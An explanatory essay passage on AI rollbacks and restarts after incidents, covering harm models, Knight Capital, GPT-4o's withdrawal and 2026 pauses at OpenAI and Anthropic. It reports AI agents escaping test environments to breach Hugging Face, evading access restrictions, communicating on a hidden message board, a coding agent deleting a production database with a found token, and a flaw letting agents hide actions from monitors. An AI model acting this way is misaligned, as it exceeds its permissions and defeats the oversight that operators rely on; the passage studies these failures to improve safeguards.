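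Outside tests would probably have missed several of the most important faults here. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, so a check of 15 requests had only an 11% chance of including at least one affected request, and one odd answer would not have set off an alarm. The three Claude Code faults of 2026 were in the product around the model. Anthropic says they did not affect its API, so even hourly tests of the model through that API would have missed them.

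## What a rollback can and cannot undo

When a release goes wrong, engineers usually roll the system back to an earlier version. This often ends the fault quickly, but it can fail if the data or software around the old version has changed. A rollback also does not reverse what the newer version has already done.

### The steps of a rollback

Suppose a company runs an assistant that books medical appointments. On Monday it releases a version that understands patients better and saves appointments in a new format. On Wednesday, staff notice that the assistant sometimes books the wrong clinic.

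1. *Decide.* Someone with the authority to act weighs the harm of continuing against the harm of going back. This step stalls if nobody knows who that person is, or if engineers want to find the cause first. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, advise developers to set the triggers and name the decision-makers before any incident.
2. *Select a version.* Engineers look for the latest version without the fault. The previous one may have it too, if the fault is several releases old. They also need the prompt, settings and serving code that went with the old weights.
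3. *Check that it still fits.* The old version may be unable to read appointments saved since Monday, or may need a database field that someone has since deleted.
4. *Shift traffic.* Moving everyone at once can overload the servers that run the old version, which is partly why OpenAI spent about 24 hours on its GPT-4o rollback in April 2025. During a slow move both versions are running, and each may save records that the other misreads.
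5. *Verify.* Engineers confirm that every server runs the chosen version and that the wrong bookings have stopped. If bookings are still going wrong, they may have missed a server, or there may be a second fault.

Sometimes the company doesn't need a full rollback. O'Brien and colleagues list narrower corrections, such as blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use a model, or removing a feature. In one of their invented scenarios, a developer raises its hourly limit on requests, which makes autonomous agents practical and leads to serious misuse. The developer then restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. The booking company could similarly switch off booking and let the assistant keep answering questions. That would stop the harm while engineers worked through steps 2 and 3.

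### How much harm a fault does before its reversal

A simple model shows which delays matter most:

$$H = N s h\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{revert}}) + U$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations a day, $s$ is the share of traffic on the faulty version, and $h$ is the share of those conversations that the fault makes harmful. The three times are in days. $U$ is the harm that happens after the rollback because the rollback did not undo its cause.

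Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and a faulty version makes one in 1,000 of its conversations harmful. Detecting the fault takes two days, deciding to roll back takes one, and the rollback itself takes one, so the fault is live for four days. It causes 4,000 harmful conversations if all users have the faulty version, or 200 if 5% do.

This comparison favours the small release too much, because faults usually take longer to notice when fewer people meet them. Suppose the company notices only after 2,000 harmful conversations have produced enough complaints. That takes two days at full traffic but 40 days at 5%. The small release then causes 2,100 harmful conversations in total, about half as many as the full release. Comparing the small release with a control group reduces the harm much further. By the earlier calculation, a team that recognises every harm needs about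 23,500 conversations in each group to tell a harm rate of 2 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000. At 5% of traffic, collecting them takes about half a day, and the total falls to roughly 120 harmful conversations.

A fast rollback helps most after a wide release. Cutting the last step from a day to an hour prevents about 960 harmful conversations at full traffic, but only 48 at 5% of traffic. System prompt edits often reach everyone at once, so a fast rollback matters most for them.

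$U$ can eventually exceed everything else. Suppose a tenth of the harmful conversations leave a false note in the assistant's memory, and each note causes another harmful conversation every week. At full traffic there are 400 notes. Ten weeks after a successful rollback, these notes have caused another 4,000 harmful conversations, as many as the fault caused while it was live.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

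A rollback can raise the rate of harm, contrary to the model's assumption. This happened at Knight Capital, a brokerage firm that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The account here comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

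In July 2012 Knight was preparing its order router for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Engineers intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

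Power Peg had become dangerous while nobody was using it. It originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop and did not retest Power Peg.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. The gradual installation probably gave little protection, because the programme that would use the new code had not begun.

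When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the original ones. Engineers looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Power Peg was still on those servers, so orders with the flag now started it there too.

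In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. The SEC does not say how much of that loss came after engineers removed the new code.

This was a failure of step 3. The engineers restored an earlier version of the code without restoring the conditions that had made it safe. The old code had been harmless in July because no order carried the flag. By 1 August orders did carry it, and removing the new code did not change that. The engineers could have disconnected the router from the market without knowing the cause, but the SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to do so. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it.

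From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". The engineers could have identified the problem from these emails, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them for diagnosis afterwards.

An AI system can fail in the same way if the meaning of its data has changed. Suppose the new booking assistant marks its most urgent patients "priority 1", but the old one treats 1 as the lowest priority. After a rollback, the old assistant would offer the most urgent patients the latest appointments. It would still pass a test on records from before the update, because its weights and prompt would be the same as they were then.

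The advice to disconnect first is harder to follow with AI systems. Knight's customers could presumably have sent their orders elsewhere for a morning, but a hospital may have nobody free to do the work of an AI assistant it relies on. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallback options with such customers in advance.

### What remains after a rollback

The operator can still undo some of the newer version's effects. If that version wrongly saved a note that a patient has no allergies, the old version will read the note and may repeat it. The operator can remove such notes if it recorded which version wrote each one. Without that record, its main option is to restore the whole memory from a backup, which also erases every correct note saved since the release. Files are harder to clean up because users often keep them outside the operator's systems. Code that Claude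 Code wrote during the weeks it was faulty in spring 2026 stayed in users' projects after Anthropic had fixed the tool.

A rollback is even less able to undo an agent's actions in other companies' systems. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was working on a task in a test environment and also deleted the backups attached to the database. Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion command, which Railway's software accepted because the token was valid.

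Returning the agent to an earlier model would not have restored any data. PocketOS recovered because Railway still had another copy. Railway used offsite "disaster backups", according to another customer's summary of Railway's account in a support request (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). PocketOS could not have counted on this. Eleven days earlier, a different customer had lost data through the same command, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

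Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but no such period if a program sent the command directly. Railway has since given direct commands the same 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware. This protects customers whatever model an agent runs, and doesn't require anyone to predict how the agent will behave.

Disclosed data usually can't be recovered, though the damage varies. Changing a leaked password limits the harm, but a patient has no similar remedy for a leaked diagnosis. A rollback also doesn't reverse decisions that users made under the influence of the withdrawn version. Someone who quit a job because a flattering chatbot praised their business plan does not get the job back when the developer restores the previous model. An operator that logs which version answered each user can at least warn the people affected.

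A developer can't roll back a model after publishing its weights. It can release a corrected version, but anyone who downloaded the faulty one can keep running it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions they propose would be largely unenforceable.

A rollback also brings back the old version's faults. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, it would remove 60 new errors but bring back 100 old ones. That is worthwhile only if the new errors are worse, for instance because they are dangerous or users have not learned to expect them. If one of the old errors was a security hole, attackers may know about it by then.

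### Keeping reversal possible

A company can lose the ability to roll back without noticing, because nothing fails until someone needs it. Storing the old weights is fairly cheap, but they are of little use without serving code that still runs them and enough servers to handle the traffic. Data formats are easier to protect, because engineers can save each record in both the old and the new format until they are sure they will not roll back. This would also avoid failures like Google's 2022 payments outage, which followed the deletion of a database field.

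Rollback procedures also need testing. If each release independently has a 5% chance of breaking the procedure, the chance that it no longer works after ten releases without a test is about 40% ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). But the tests can themselves cause incidents. In October 2011, Knight Capital ran a weekend disaster-recovery test, and on Monday one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data to quote prices, which lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but did not consider more broadly how it would stop erroneous orders.

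Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured how often an automated rollback works. They studied embodied agents, AI systems that control a robot, on a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill is a separate module that engineers can upgrade. A new module first undergoes compatibility checks and isolated tests, then a trial in which it receives live inputs while the old module still controls the arm. If it passes, it replaces the old module, and monitoring software restores the old one if performance deteriorates.

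The researchers disturbed the arm after upgrades, for example with noisy sensors or delayed movements, and recorded whether a rollback returned it to a safe working state. About one in five of the 240 attempts failed, even though the system had been built around the ability to reverse upgrades. The success rate was 79.6% overall and between 78% and 82% for each kind of disturbance.

One of the compatibility checks tests whether the upgrade can still be reversed, including whether the old module can still load and the monitor can still recognise known signs of failure. Qin and colleagues give the example of an upgrade that makes the arm grip harder and skips a step that aligns it with the object. The arm succeeds more often, but the rollback procedure relied on the alignment step. The researchers estimate that without this check, rollbacks would succeed only 58.3% of the time. The arm's success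 at its ordinary tasks would barely change, from 67.7% to 67.5%, so a team that tested only task performance would not notice that it had lost much of its ability to roll back.

The researchers calculated the 58.3% from recorded runs instead of repeating the experiment. They also planted the faulty upgrades themselves, and their checks may do worse on faults that nobody designed. Recovery is also easier in the simulator, which can restore an earlier state instantly, while a real arm may first have to put down what it is holding. An agent that sends emails or moves money has a similar problem, because restoring its software does not bring back the emails or the money.

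### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Companies retire old versions partly because running them costs money and takes attention. But some users may depend on the old version, in which case removing it harms them.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that there was no transition period. Accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5, and conversations begun with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

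OpenAI was probably able to reverse the decision so quickly because it had never stopped running GPT-4o for API developers. It also did not have to withdraw GPT-5, since the two models could run side by side. If it had shut down GPT-4o entirely, it would have needed to find servers for the model during a busy launch.

Users objected for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who used it in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Many also resented having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they show the kinds of harm people reported but not how common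 these were among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o with its known weaknesses. Shortly before withdrawing it, OpenAI had acknowledged, in a post that Willison quotes, that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some of the users who most wanted it back may have been among those it put at most risk. Removing it without warning could also hurt these users, so neither removing nor restoring it was clearly the safe choice.

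OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time after 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate how many people depended on it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, most of those users could not have chosen it. Business and education customers could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI.

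Users protested again when GPT-4o was retired in February 2026, despite two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said there was no adequate replacement. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts, and the hashtag again selects for people who objected. Still, two weeks is a short time to rebuild work or habits that developed over more than a year.

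Developers also lost access to the later GPT-4o when OpenAI removed its alias, *chatgpt-4o-latest*, on 17 February. According to Wu, OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of that version, and the newest snapshot available is from November 2024. A company that had built its product on the alias could therefore go back only to an older model, which might behave differently.

### Whether easy reversal encourages careless release

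A team that can undo a release in minutes may test it less carefully beforehand. The exposure model gives a rough idea of how much this would matter. If faster rollbacks cut the time a bad release is live from four days to one, each bad release in the earlier full-traffic example causes 1,000 harmful conversations instead of 4,000. The team would have to make more than four times as many bad releases for the faster rollbacks to increase total harm.

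The margin is much smaller if part of the harm is immediate and permanent. Suppose each bad release also leaks data in its first hour, and the leak is as serious as 5,000 harmful conversations. Each bad release then does as much harm as 9,000 such conversations with the slow rollback and 6,000 with the fast one, so 50% more bad releases would cancel the benefit of the faster rollback. A team could easily become that much less careful, particularly if it judges itself by how quickly it recovers.

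When a rollback is difficult, the opposite danger is that companies keep a bad version running for too long. O'Brien and colleagues warn that developers may hesitate to restrict a model because of the damage to their reputation and revenue, and because competitors may not do the same. A slow or risky rollback procedure gives them another reason to wait.

It therefore makes sense to keep rollbacks easy and to base the amount of review each change gets on the harm that a rollback could not undo. An edit that only makes a chatbot's tone more formal may need little more than a quick test and a reliable rollback. Giving an agent permission to delete customers' databases needs a full review, even if the company can restore the previous model within minutes.

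## Restarting a system after a pause

Sometimes a company has no safe version to roll back to, so it has to stop the system and repair it. OpenAI and Anthropic halted models, tests or training runs in 2026 and then had to decide when to restart them. A restart is also a transition, and it has some risks that an ordinary release does not.

### What can go wrong in a restart

On 4 July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research environment overloaded an internal server and caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the server. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, but by 8 July agents had regained internet access, which the tests were meant to prevent. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

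The engineers had repaired the fault they could see. In late May, another team at OpenAI had noticed an agent accessing the internet and using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents were communicating on any scale. Rebuilding the server also happened to delete the agents' messages, which may have made the problem look solved.

The system's surroundings can also change during a pause. AIChE's *Be Smart*, advice for chemical plants reopening after COVID-19 shutdowns, lists overdue inspections, corrosion and disabled alarms among the things to check. At an AI company, engineers might forget to switch a filter back on after turning it off during the investigation, or another team might have updated a tool the model uses.

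New safeguards have had little testing in real use. If a company adds five safeguards before a restart, and each independently has a 5% chance of a serious mistake in its setup, the chance of at least one such mistake is 23%.

Staff also have reasons to hurry. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the security work that followed the Hugging Face attack brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A similar hurry to resume production contributed to the Flixborough disaster.

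### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored what it did. The model sometimes got around restrictions on its access to finish a task. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not detected this behavior, so the company paused staff access.

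Engineers then built incident-derived evaluations, which recreate the conditions of the real failures and measure whether the system fails again. OpenAI also retrained the model, because it had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. Training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. Its earlier controls mostly judged one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions.

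Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

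This was a sensible order of work, but the replay test is weak evidence. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases. If there were 20 and the safeguards caught the misbehaviour in all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper bound). The reconstruction was also imperfect, and the model's behaviour varies from run to run, so it may not have misbehaved in every replay. If it misbehaved in only ten, the upper bound rises to 26%. OpenAI rated the severity of the misses itself and mentions no outside check of the results. One of the misses did no damage partly because the model's command failed to run.

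It is easier for a repaired system to score well on an evaluation built from past incidents than on a new problem, because engineers designed the repair around those same incidents. OpenAI found that models that did better on these evaluations also behaved more safely in real use, but it gave no figures.

The same difficulty arose with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested it on an evaluation, informed by the Hugging Face attack, that gives the model a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. If the test had 100 runs, Astra's true rate could still be about 3%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

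A repair can also miss other places where the same danger exists. OpenAI was monitoring the long-horizon model's internal use that summer, but its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations in July. OpenAI later calculated that the monitors it had by then would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because engineers had improved those monitors using what they learned from the attack.

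### OpenAI's training pauses

On 20 July, after discovering the attack, OpenAI shut down the container service that its training runs used, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

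On 18 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. It wanted more evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour and the safeguards, but did not say how much would be enough. Mia Glaese, who leads its safety work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported. Ten days later OpenAI started the large run, after adding new measures to its training environment, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*.

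OpenAI paused again within a month. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. One of the new monitors detected the access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The August repairs had therefore left at least one way for a model to reach the internet, but they seem to have improved detection. In July, agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before OpenAI's own alerts led to an investigation.

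Mother Jones reported that OpenAI said in late September it would resume training only once its test environments were secure enough to contain its models and it had live monitoring. It disconnected the environments from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape. Engineers fixed these problems, and training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

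These break-out tests are better evidence than a replay because the agents could find weaknesses that nobody had thought of. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could exploit one with more effort.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a pilot review from earlier in the year that had also found flaws. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

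By November, OpenAI had a central system called Control Room that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop working until it recovers. The Insider also reports that every task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification.

Being able to stop the model in 35 seconds matters less if a person has to make the decision. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a problem. Staff were then supposed to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The 35 seconds would equal about 1% of that hour. Control Room helps much more when the monitor triggers the stop automatically, which it can now do.

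### Anthropic's tests and training exercises

Anthropic paused some cybersecurity evaluations after three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models reached the internet and other organisations' systems during security tests. The company blamed a misconfigured environment run by a third party. It paused external evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones briefly, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

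Anthropic announced the restart of external tests on 31 August. A new classifier watches for a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would have caught the earlier incidents. This is another replay test on known failures, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic reprend les tests cyber externes de Claude avec de nouveaux garde-fous* points out that independent evaluators still need to measure how often the classifier misses an escape.

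Outside testers also have to check that the environment is isolated before each series of tests, instead of assuming that the earlier configuration is still in place. They make a supervised attempt to escape from it and confirm that the task has a solution. The last check addresses a cause of the trouble at OpenAI, where 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

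Anthropic restarted its training in parts. It had flagged problems in more than 10% of its training exercises and paused some of the riskier ones for several weeks while it added a system to avoid rewarding models for evading monitoring. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that most had resumed by the end of August, while others were still waiting for human review or further changes.

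A later delay was not a response to an incident. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. He said it would wait longer if progress on security was unsatisfactory, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research runs continued.

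### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to pause two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

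The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If one attempt in 100 succeeded and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

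The restored product also behaved differently. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless programming requests. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks, reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified that result, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Even a much smaller drop would be a regression for programmers, and testing only the safeguards would not detect it.

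It is unclear what standard Fable 5 had to meet to return. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the strength of the safeguards does not explain why the model was too dangerous on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June.

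### The restarts against a pre-startup review

The pre-startup safety review that US law requires of chemical plants covers the first four items in the table. The last two come from AIChE, which advises plants to record the condition they find their equipment in and to set hold points, where staff check that everything is in order before continuing. "Met" means the company has publicly described doing what the item calls for. In most cases, nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

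| Item | OpenAI evaluations, July | OpenAI long-horizon model | OpenAI training, August and October | Anthropic tests and training, August | Fable 5, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System matches its safety design | Unmet: agents got out again | Partly met: small replay test | Met in October: break-out tests and repairs | Met: isolation checks before each series of tests | Met: Anthropic and CAISI tested the safeguards |
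| Operating and emergency procedures ready | Unmet: poor escalation of warnings | Partly met: monitor can pause a session | Met: alerts and a rule for pausing | Met: classifier ends the task and alerts a person | Unknown |
| Change reviewed and authorised | Unknown | Reviewed, approver unknown | Reviewed, approver unknown | Reviewed, approver unknown | Met: government approval |
| Staff informed and trained | Unmet: leaders lacked the May warning | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
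| Current state recorded | Unmet: message board overlooked | Partly met: known failures collected | Met in August: each workload examined | Met: exercises screened for problems | Partly met: old safeguards retested |
| Hold points | Unknown | Met: limited access first | Met in August, unknown in October | Met: some exercises stayed on hold | Apparently unmet: worldwide return in one day |

Staff training is the least visible item, since the company may have trained staff without announcing it. The July restart shows why training matters, because the company already had the missing information.

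AIChE also suggests appointing an officer to watch the startup, with authority to stop it. The long-horizon model's monitor can pause a session, but the user, who is probably waiting for the model to finish, then decides whether to continue. Someone with no stake in the task would be a better judge of whether an alarm is false.

### Who should authorise a restart

After the July attack, OpenAI promised clearer internal rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Anthropic wants outsiders to have a stronger role, and Amodei has proposed a law under which government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models and a regulator could ban a dangerous release. According to Mother Jones, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards that a third party has approved.

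One argument for leaving the decision to the developer is that it knows the system best and can act fastest. A slow approval can also delay safety work, which often needs the same models and computers as other research. When OpenAI moved its paused workloads to more secure environments in August, it prioritized those for safety and alignment.

The Fable 5 case supports another objection to outside control. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. If so, the suspension took a useful product away from all its users while denying attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also complains that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a new way around a model's safeguards. Outside approval could also make safeguards too strict, because an official who approves a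 restart may be blamed for a later attack but seldom for the harmless requests that a stricter filter blocks.

Developers have an incentive to restart too early, because they lose money and research time every day of a pause, while other people bear much of the harm from a bad restart, as Hugging Face did in July. Outsiders also had no chance to object beforehand to OpenAI's October restart, because the company announced it 22 days later, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

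A second team of testers can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose the developer's testers find 20 flaws, an outside team working separately finds ten, and five flaws are on both lists. Half of the outside team's flaws were also on the developer's list, so the developer has probably found about half of the total. That suggests about 40 flaws, of which the two teams have found 25 and missed about 15. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easiest flaws.

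Amodei's proposals would require a company to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, but the regulator's power to ban, as reported, applies to releases. A company restarting an internal evaluation, as OpenAI did in July, would need to assess the risks first, but a regulator might have no power to stop it. Limiting outside control to released models would be hard to justify after that attack, because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release.

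It might work for the developer to publish its restart conditions when the pause begins, and for an outside body to check whether it has met them. That body would need to know less about the system than if it had to judge safety itself, and a deadline for its answer would limit the delay. The conditions would have to be more specific than those OpenAI set in September, because nobody can check whether security is "strong enough" without knowing which attacks it must withstand and for how long.
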